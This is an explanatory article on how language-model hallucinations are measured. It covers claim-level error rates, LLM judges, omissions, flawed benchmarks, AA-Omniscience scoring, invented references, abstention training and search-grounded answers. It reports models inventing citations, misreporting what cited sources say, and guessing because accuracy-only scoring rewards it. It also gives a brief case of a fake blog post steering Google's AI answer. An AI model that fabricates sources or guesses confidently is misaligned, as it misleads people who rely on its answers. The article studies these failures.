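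In practice, errors tend to come in groups. A model that confuses two people in an article may get every later claim about them wrong, and some articles are harder than others. With the same 1% of claims wrong, grouping puts the errors into fewer summaries. If each error affected four claims at once, a 20-claim summary would have five independent groups, and 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of summaries would contain an error. If one mistake made all 20 claims wrong, 1% would. The share could be at most 20%, if no summary had more than one error. The 18% is therefore close to the worst case, and the real share is probably lower.

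HALoGEN's hallucination score is based on claims, while Vectara's public leaderboard gives the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. Rates also depend on how results are averaged. If one output has 1 error in 2 claims and another has 1 error in 20, HALoGEN would average 50% and 5% to get 27.5%, but pooling all the claims gives 2 errors in 22, or 9%.

### People, questions and language models as judges

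Researchers check automatic judges against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Long sources make labelling harder, because even a careful reader can miss a small error. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each sample in TRIVIA+ up to six times. The sources for the answers in this dataset average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. Human labels can be wrong, and annotators often disagree over borderline cases.

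Question-based checks were an early way to automate the work. A program generates questions about the summary, answers them from the source, and compares the answers with the summary. Wanner and colleagues note that these methods generally cover only noun phrases and compare answers by their wording. For drug X, a program might generate the question "What does drug X lower?" and find "blood pressure" in both texts. It would never generate a question about "safely", because that is an adverb. A question about whom the drug works in would produce the answers "adults" and "adults over 65", which a comparison of words might accept as a match.

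A language model acting as judge can read the whole sentence in context. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared GPT-4o mini and ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference answer, against three people who graded 200 short answers. Agreement with the people was 0.723 for GPT-4o mini and 0.142 for ROUGE. The graders considered about 60% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong to be right. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it exaggerates how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers.

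Summaries are harder to judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries they catch and the share of faithful ones they pass. Guessing scores 50%. The best existing method reached 68.8% on FaithBench, a collection of article summaries on which automatic detectors had often disagreed.

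Their own method, FaithJudge, gives the language model acting as judge examples of errors in other summaries of the same article. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries by different models, in which people have marked the errors. To judge one summary, the language model receives the other nine, with the faulty passages, the relevant parts of the article and a label for how serious each error is. It can then look for the same misreadings in the new summary. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.0%. F1, which here combines correct verdicts on hallucinated and faithful summaries, rose from a previous best of 63.7% to 82.1%. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones.

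The 68.8% and the 84.0% both came from OpenAI's o3-mini, so the gain came from the examples and the new prompt. GPT-4o also improved, from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small Llama-3.1 8B stayed at about 61%. These figures leave out summaries that people had labelled benign or questionable, which FaithJudge classified much less reliably. The method also needs human labels for other summaries of the same article, so it suits a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but it can't check a summary of a document with no labelled summaries.

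Tamber and colleagues also found that splitting a summary into claims does not always help a model judge it. Across four datasets, GPT-4o averaged 77.4% when it judged whole summaries and 73.0% when it judged separate claims, although the prompts also differed. AlignScore, a much smaller detector, did better with separate claims, scoring 65.2% compared with 58.3% for whole summaries. Powerful models can apparently use context that splitting removes.

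Adding more judges does not necessarily improve accuracy. A majority vote of four models, including o3-mini, scored 80.2% on FaithBench, below o3-mini alone. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE* that language models share training data and preferences, for instance for longer answers, so they often make the same mistakes, which a vote can reinforce. Their statistical method estimates these shared influences from the pattern of scores and separates them from quality. It reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

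### Scoring omissions

A model that copies out the whole article makes no unsupported statements, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. Claim precision cannot detect omissions, which Ravichander and colleagues list among HALoGEN's limitations. Measuring omissions requires a second list, of facts from the source. *LongRecall* (2025) gives the usual formula, which can be written as:

> coverage = facts on the list that the output entails ÷ all facts on the list

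Researchers also call this recall. For drug X, the list might have seven facts. The better summary in the table is "In a trial in adults over 65, drug X lowered blood pressure on average, but some patients stopped because of dizziness."

| Source fact | Faulty summary | Better summary | Possible weight for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X lowered blood pressure on average | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| The average fall was 8 points | No | No | 0 |
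| The trial lasted 12 weeks | No | No | 0 |
| 120 people took part | No | No | 0 |
| They were over 65 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Some patients stopped because of dizziness | No | Yes | 3 |
| Nine patients did so | No | No | 0 |

The faulty summary covers one of the seven facts, or 14%, if "lowers" counts as a match for "lowered on average". The better one covers three, or 43%, which seems low for a sentence that includes everything most patients need. Weighting the facts by importance, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes, gives the faulty summary 33% and the better one 100%. If a doctor also gave the 8 points a weight of 2, the better summary would score 75%.

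Even with an agreed list of facts, matching claims to it is difficult, because it may take several claims together to cover one fact. An output of 20 claims has over a million possible combinations. The greater problem is that people disagree about which facts to list and how much weight to give each. In *Artemis* (2020), judges selecting content for summaries agreed at a level of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *HighRES* (2019) attributes low agreement in a similar task mainly to differing opinions about which parts of an article matter.

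Simple percentages hide this disagreement between annotators. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) examined which statements in a text are important enough for a summary and found that about 90% were not. Two annotators who each picked a random 10% would agree on 82% of the statements, nearly always because both had left a statement out. The study therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and finds only moderate agreement by strict standards.

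One way to avoid the problem is to take the list of facts from a reference summary written by an expert. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) splits the reference summary into short "atomic content units", which annotators then look for in each machine summary. This makes checking more consistent, but the score then depends on what one writer thought important.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses motor races, where structured data can confirm every pit stop and change of position, to avoid relying on a writer's choice. When the prompt told five models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Low coverage therefore isn't simply the result of asking for too little. On open-ended race summaries, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a coverage of 0.42 and a precision of 0.49, so it left out much of what mattered and added many claims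 that the data could not confirm. The models ranked differently by precision than by F1, which combines precision with coverage. Few of the documents that people want summarised come with a complete list of facts to check against.

### Tests that answer length can solve

Researchers also need collections of good and bad outputs to test the detectors. One of the best known, HaluEval, contains answers that ChatGPT wrote when told to hallucinate. *Chainpoll* (2023) pointed out that in HaluEval's question-answering part, the hallucinated answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the hallucinated ones do. A detector that checked only whether an answer had at least 25 characters would therefore catch 95% of the hallucinations.

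Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues measured the fault in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and negation. It scored 0.973 on HaluEval, which they attribute to the difference in length between hallucinated and correct answers. They also found the same problem in HaluBench, a newer test that took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval.

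Tests that use artificial errors make detectors look far better than they are. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66–69% on collections of errors that models had made without prompting. They add that the labels in artificial collections are doubtful, because a model told to hallucinate may give a correct answer, and answers labelled correct may contain natural errors.

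Features other than length can also reveal which answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, Namjoo and colleagues' classifier used the six features to pick out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, without using the questions. Negation helped most, which is partly legitimate because the right response to a misconception is often "no". Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and brought the classifier close to chance. On MedHallu, a medical test, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.821, against 0.710 for word count alone.

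Some older results also depend on how researchers decided which answers were wrong. Many papers used ROUGE, which can mark a correct answer as a hallucination because the answer is longer than the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* re-scored several hallucination detectors, using a language model instead of ROUGE to judge the answers. The score for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds its own words, fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of Mistral's answers. (The paper reports a 45.9% fall because it divides by the lower figure; relative to the original score, the fall is 31%.) On Llama's answers, perplexity's average score hardly changed. The paper also found that simple statistics of answer length could rival semantic entropy, a detector that estimates a model's uncertainty from several answers to each question.

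## Questions answered from the model's memory

When a question has one short correct answer, such as a name, date or number, the response is much easier to grade than a summary. The model gets the answer right, gets it wrong or abstains, so graders don't have to split the response into claims or decide which omissions matter. But two tests can rank the same models differently if they score abstentions differently, and one well-known test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread.

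### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without documents, search or other tools.

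In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe using an automated agent to build the original version. The agent took facts from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and turned them into questions that only an expert in the field should be able to answer. It reworded or dropped ambiguous questions, and dropped those that tested familiarity with one document instead of the subject, such as one about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough, so models should make far more errors on it than on everyday questions.

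The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and to prefer abstaining to giving a wrong answer. Most people don't add such an instruction to their own questions, so they may see more guessing than there was in the test.

A second language model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a response that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis calculates three measures from these grades:

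> accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
>
> net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions
>
> hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all responses that were not correct

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains every time scores 0. When the test first appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have placed fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

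### What the hallucination rate means

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two figures is the share of wrong answers, so it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. It abstains on the other 9 or gets them only partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

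The 57% rate covers only the 21 questions that the model did not get right. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly, rather than abstaining or giving a partly right answer. Someone who asks it 100 questions of this difficulty will get about 12 wrong answers, not 57.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets at most about 4 questions in 100 wrong, whatever its accuracy. At the 48% accuracy assumed in the comparison below, it would get 2 in 100 wrong.

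| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon, at 48% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined or partly right | 9 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 4% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 67 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 43 | 42 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 4 points | 31 | 40 |

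Fable's hallucination rate is about 14 times Argon's, but it also gives 31 more right answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, Fable scores 79 − 12k and Argon scores 48 − 2k, so Fable scores higher when k is below 3.1. This threshold depends on Argon's accuracy. It would be about 4 if Argon's accuracy were 40%, and a little under 2 if it were 60%.

Under the confidence rule of Kalai and colleagues, a model facing a penalty of 3 points should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Fable is better for someone who wants as many leads as possible and will check the answers anyway. Argon suits someone who will act on an answer without checking it, if they can look up answers to the half of the questions it leaves open. The calculation assumes that neither model behaves differently when the stakes change. In the experiments by Kalai and colleagues, some models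 guessed less when the prompt stated a penalty, so the real crossover could be elsewhere.

A model that has memorised few facts can also have a low hallucination rate if it abstains on nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, and is so small that it is unlikely to have memorised many expert facts.

A model's hallucination rate, unlike its net score, can get worse when the model answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one of the nine questions that it now leaves open, it would have 80 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because 12 is a larger share of 20 than of 21. This affects rankings, since Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points to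 the index, and the share of misses that are not hallucinations contributes up to 5. With the additional right answer, Fable's total from these two measures would fall from 10.04 to 10.00 points.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. By the definition above, o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 97% and GPT-5-mini had a rate of 25%. By the same arithmetic as before, their net scores would be −56 and −5, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

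Some of the answers credited to Fable may come from another model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, its software can pass the request to a fallback model, and the leaderboard entry includes those responses. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, the fallback model responded in about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

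### How a new grader and new questions moved the scores

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. Those figures are for the whole Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience then had a weight of 12%, and the update also changed three other tests, so they are weak evidence of how much scores on AA-Omniscience itself changed.

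The published results for Fable 5 suggest a larger effect. At its launch in June, it had a net score of 40 and The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55%, which together imply that it answered about 61% of questions correctly and 21% incorrectly. In September, after the change of grader, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which imply that it answered 22% incorrectly and had a net score of 43.

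The share of wrong answers hardly changed, while accuracy rose by four points and the hallucination rate by almost nine. The most likely explanation is that the new grader accepted some answers that the old one had marked as only partly right. That would raise the hallucination rate by leaving fewer misses in its denominator. In the overall index, the gain from accuracy and the loss from the hallucination rate would almost cancel out, so the index can change little even when one of its parts changes considerably.

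In October, Artificial Analysis changed the questions more drastically, cutting the set from 6,000 to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, along with the 600 it had published with the first version, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models scored lower on the new set, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the questions, not to a decline in the models. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

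Fable 5.1 scored about 43 on the old questions in September, with 24 wrong answers per 100. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the new questions, with 12 wrong answers per 100. Because the questions changed, the exact size of the 24-point gain means little. But easier questions probably don't explain the gain, since the revision made the test harder for most models.

Version 1.1 also has public questions, which could eventually make the test less reliable if developers train on them. There was no sign of this at launch, when scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models and had a correlation of 0.991.

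Newer models do not always abstain more often. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 per 100 questions, so the additional answers were right about half the time. The net score stayed level, accuracy set a record for the test, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The Decoder reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but whose hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Both cases fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers benefit when their models guess if others judge those models by accuracy, although neither case shows why Anthropic's models changed.

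### Invented references

References are harder for a model to recall correctly than single facts, because a complete reference combines many details. A journal reference can have seven: the authors, title, journal, year, volume, pages and DOI (a code that links to the paper). If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 48% of its references will be entirely correct.

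Mallett (2025), in *Study*, describes an experiment at Deakin University in which ChatGPT wrote six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The reviews contained 176 references:

| Result | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real and accurate | 77 | 44% |
| Real, but with errors such as a wrong date, page number or DOI | 64 | 36% |
| Invented | 35 | 20% |

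A working link did not prove that a reference existed. ChatGPT supplied a DOI for about 33 of the 35 invented references. Of those DOIs, 64% led to a real paper on an unrelated topic, and the rest were invalid. A reader who only checks that the link opens would accept most of the invented references that came with a DOI. To catch them, the reader has to compare the title and authors on the linked page with those in the reference.

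Mallett's article, from November 2025, names only ChatGPT and not the model behind it. In the same month, the most accurate models on AA-Omniscience answered 39% of the questions correctly, so the proportions probably exaggerate the problem in current models. But the error still arises in the same way. A literature review needs references, and a model that writes one from memory has to fill in every field or leave the reference looking unfinished. If it cannot abstain in part, for example by giving the author and title but leaving out a DOI it does not know, it is under the same pressure to guess as on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, and it can invent court cases as well as papers.

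### How models learn to abstain

The easiest way to reduce false answers is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks the evidence. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models, mostly with short texts supplied alongside the questions. The instruction cut GPT-4o's false answers from 30% of 50 items to none, but it also made the model decline one of the ten questions it should have answered.

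In a further test without any supplied text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined, as instructed, to answer any of the 100 questions, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 62. Hintsanen counted every answer in that test as a hallucination, even if it was true. The result therefore measures how well the models follow instructions, not whether they recognise what they know.

Developers can train a model to routinely abstain when it doesn't know an answer. In supervised training, they test the model on questions with known answers to find where its knowledge appears to end. They then write example answers that express uncertainty beyond that point and train the model to imitate them.

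Reinforcement learning lets the model try out responses and rewards the better ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used this reward, where τ is the confidence that the prompt asks for:

> correct answer: 1 − τ
>
> wrong answer: −τ
>
> abstention: 0

This scoring rule is the confidence rule of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale, so answering raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer gains 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

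The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average of the others. This is a problem when the model rarely abstains. If all eight responses are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The model then learns which answers are better but nothing about the penalty for being wrong. It learns about that penalty only from groups that include both answers and abstentions.

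Terven and colleagues compared this training with leaving the answering model unchanged and training a selector to decide which of its answers to show. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, for both. To build the selector, they had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, then trained a modified copy of it on the 8,000 results to predict whether an answer was right. The system shows an answer only if its predicted probability of being right, adjusted using a separate set of questions, is above τ. A simpler filter replaces the selector with the original model's confidence when asked whether its answer is true, adjusted in the same way.

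### Errors avoided and correct answers lost

The main test, published in October 2026, used 2,000 new trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. The figures below are calculated from the published averages over the two thresholds. The last two columns compare each method with the original model when its prompt simply included the threshold.

| Method, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors avoided | Right answers lost |
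|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| Original model with simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Original model with trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 29.6 | 18.9 |

All three methods removed more than four-fifths of the errors, but they lost very different numbers of right answers. For every ten errors avoided, the simple filter lost about ten right answers, reinforcement learning between eight and nine, and the selector between six and seven. The selector and the simple filter worked on the same answers, so the selector's advantage over the filter comes entirely from choosing better among them. Most of that advantage appeared at the 85% threshold, where the simple filter showed only two answers in 2,000. The selector showed about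 21% of the answers there and was wrong on 11% of those.

Under this reward, the original model averaged −0.141 points per question, the best reinforcement-learning version 0.009 and the selector 0.042. Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain often, but it still scored barely above zero, which is what a system that never answers would score.

A reward that depended on the requested threshold beat a fixed one in two training runs and lost in the third, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helps. The results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because each run used only 504 questions on a single processor, and commercial laboratories can train on far more.

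The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because it accepted only listed wordings, apart from small differences in formatting. One annotator, working with labels that ChatGPT had proposed, reviewed 150 responses and judged that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were correct. The sample was not representative, so this does not give the grader's error rate, but the table probably overstates how often the model was wrong. After Terven and colleagues applied the corrections, the selector still outperformed the simple filter on TriviaQA.

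The selector did worse on 500 questions from NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions. It still beat the simple filter on average, but its score of −0.012 was below that of a system that always abstains. If its probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 35% of the answers it showed at the 65% threshold would have been wrong, but the grader marked 46% wrong, compared with 16% on TriviaQA. Corrections from the review brought the average score closer to zero but not above it. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA alone. A developer using such a selector for medical or legal questions would probably have to adjust them again on questions of that kind.

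## Questions answered from documents and web search

Web search makes up for most of what a model has not memorised, at least when a question has one short answer. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% with search, for a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. SimpleQA's creators estimate that about 3% of their own reference answers are wrong, so the test leaves almost no room for improvement. Errors are much more common when people ask about subjects such as tax rules, court cases and the morning's news, where an answer can run to several paragraphs with links. Many of these errors are mismatches between the answer and the pages it links to.

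### One question from search to citation

Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer above the search results, gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and the *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. The New York Times described the error in an article that the Miami Herald also ran, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Producing such an answer takes five steps, and each can fail.

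The software starts by turning the question into a search query. A follow-up such as "and when did it open?" makes this harder, because the software has to work out from the conversation what "it" refers to. If the user misremembers a name, a query that repeats it may return results about the wrong event.

A search engine then retrieves pages, but it may find nothing relevant or only poor sources. The AI Overview on the museum linked to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photos of a visit, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. It did not link to the newspaper report.

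A page can also be out of date. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, Microsoft's Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it answered a question about bird flu, and said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Other pages are deliberately misleading. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcaster, published a blog post that placed him first in a hot-dog-eating championship he had invented. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the championship. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that misleading sources also affect answers about the war in Ukraine.

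Web pages can be long, so the software often gives the model only the passages that seem most relevant. The software can pick the wrong passages, or include a rule but leave out the exception two paragraphs later. The year in the answer about the museum could depend on which sentence the software selected from the Wikipedia page.

The model then writes an answer, and it can misread the sources it retrieved. Someone asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees, but said there was no record of his induction. A model can also fill gaps with information from its training. In May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. The outdated claim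 probably came from training and the date from the search.

A model should abstain if the passages don't contain the answer, but models rarely do. The four assistants in the EBU's study refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites earlier audits of AI search tools that found the same tendency.

Finally, the system adds citations to its answer, and a link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence. When ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was pope, it cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. Of the three pages linked in the answer about Marley's museum, one didn't give the date, one was too vague to settle it and one gave two possible years.

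### Which step fails most often

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, traced errors to these steps. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write questions from that day's BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each of the 2,100 questions was about a detail, such as a figure or a place, and had five possible answers. The researchers tested six chatbots on them with web search switched on. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions.

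In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), 1,497 of the 12,600 chatbot answers were wrong. Three language models sorted the errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same topic that gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave the share as 10–12%. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Their average accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

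With search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. This was still well above the 20% expected from guessing, even though the models' training had ended before these events, so the models could evidently work out many answers from background knowledge and the listed options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options on one later day, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points on average, so the scores above 90% overstate how well the models answer ordinary questions, which come without options.

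The ranking of the chatbots also depends on which sites they are allowed to read. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from collecting its articles without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. GPT-5's accuracy of 85.0% may be partly due to the BBC's restriction.

Small mistakes in the question lowered accuracy far more. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of a set of questions about US and Canadian news, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the original questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so noticing the mistake was not enough to get the answer right. Grok 4 flagged only 59%, but its search often found the correct facts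 anyway.

### The FACTS tests of search and grounding

Google's FACTS benchmarks test separately whether a model can find information and whether it can keep to a document it is given. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the search test, which has 1,884 questions. Most take several steps to answer. One question is which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came first. All models use the same search engine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash checks each answer against a reference answer.

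For the grounding test, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The model has to answer, summarise or rewrite using only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each fail a response if the document doesn't support even one of its claims. They also fail responses that are too vague to be useful, so a model can't score well by writing almost nothing.

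These are the results from December 2025, in percent. The share of wrong answers is what remains after the right and declined ones.

| Model | Search: right | Search: wrong | Search: declined | Grounding: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 69.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.8 | 17.9 | 7.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 | 62.1 |
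| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 23.5 | 12.6 | 74.2 |

The scores date from late 2025, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4 and OpenAI to GPT-6. The scores show that a model can do well at one of the two skills and badly at the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 15 models at grounding (keeping to a document) but one of the weakest at search, while o3 was decent at search but failed nearly two-thirds of the grounding requests.

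The search test also gives a rough idea of how much search helps. Cheng and colleagues discarded every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, so its score without search on the remaining questions was zero. With search, it answered 60.0% of them correctly. Some of that gain is luck, because the model would probably have got a few right on a second attempt without search.

The grounding scores are probably too low because the judges are too strict. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply that people found 68 of the responses ungrounded. GPT-5 flagged 115 as ungrounded, but people agreed on only 46 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75, and people agreed on 33. On average, the two judges rated 70% of the responses as grounded, while people rated 79% as grounded. If the judges behave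 similarly on the benchmark, a score of about 70% could mean that nearly 80% of the responses were grounded.

Even a 70% chance that a response has no unsupported claims implies a low error rate per claim. If the response makes 20 claims and errors are independent, that rate is under 2%.

### HalluHard and the limits of search

HalluHard produces much higher rates. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For each subject except programming, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the questions and checked up to five claims per answer.

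The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, looks up the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and decides whether the source exists and contains the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. In one case, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

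The rates below are percentages of claims, except for programming, where they are percentages of whole answers.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | Same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |

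Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. In law, it made no clear difference to GPT-5.2, whose score changed by two points on at most 1,500 claims, which could easily be chance. Fan and colleagues report an overall average of 30.2% for Opus with search. This average combines results for individual claims with results for whole answers, but leaving out programming barely changes it.

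Web search prevented most invented references. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a missing or wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still contained something the cited source did not support. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model might see only the abstract and then describe details from the rest of the paper. Opus may have had a lower rate of unsupported claims because it cited more encyclopedia pages, which are easier to open.

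Errors also carried over from one answer to the next because the model processes the whole conversation each time. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared in later answers.

The judge is reasonably good but has had little testing. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about content, and the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge's errors are far too small to explain the gap between searching and not searching, but they could explain a difference of a few points between two models.

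Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right source, which models then read well. Fan and colleagues find that models cite a real source and then misreport its content. Both can be right because the tasks differ. Picking one figure out of a news article, with five options given, requires much less careful reading than writing several paragraphs about a research paper. In the FACTS grounding test, models stay fairly close to a document when given all of it. In longer answers, models seem weakest on details about sources they have seen only in part.

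### News questions in deployed products

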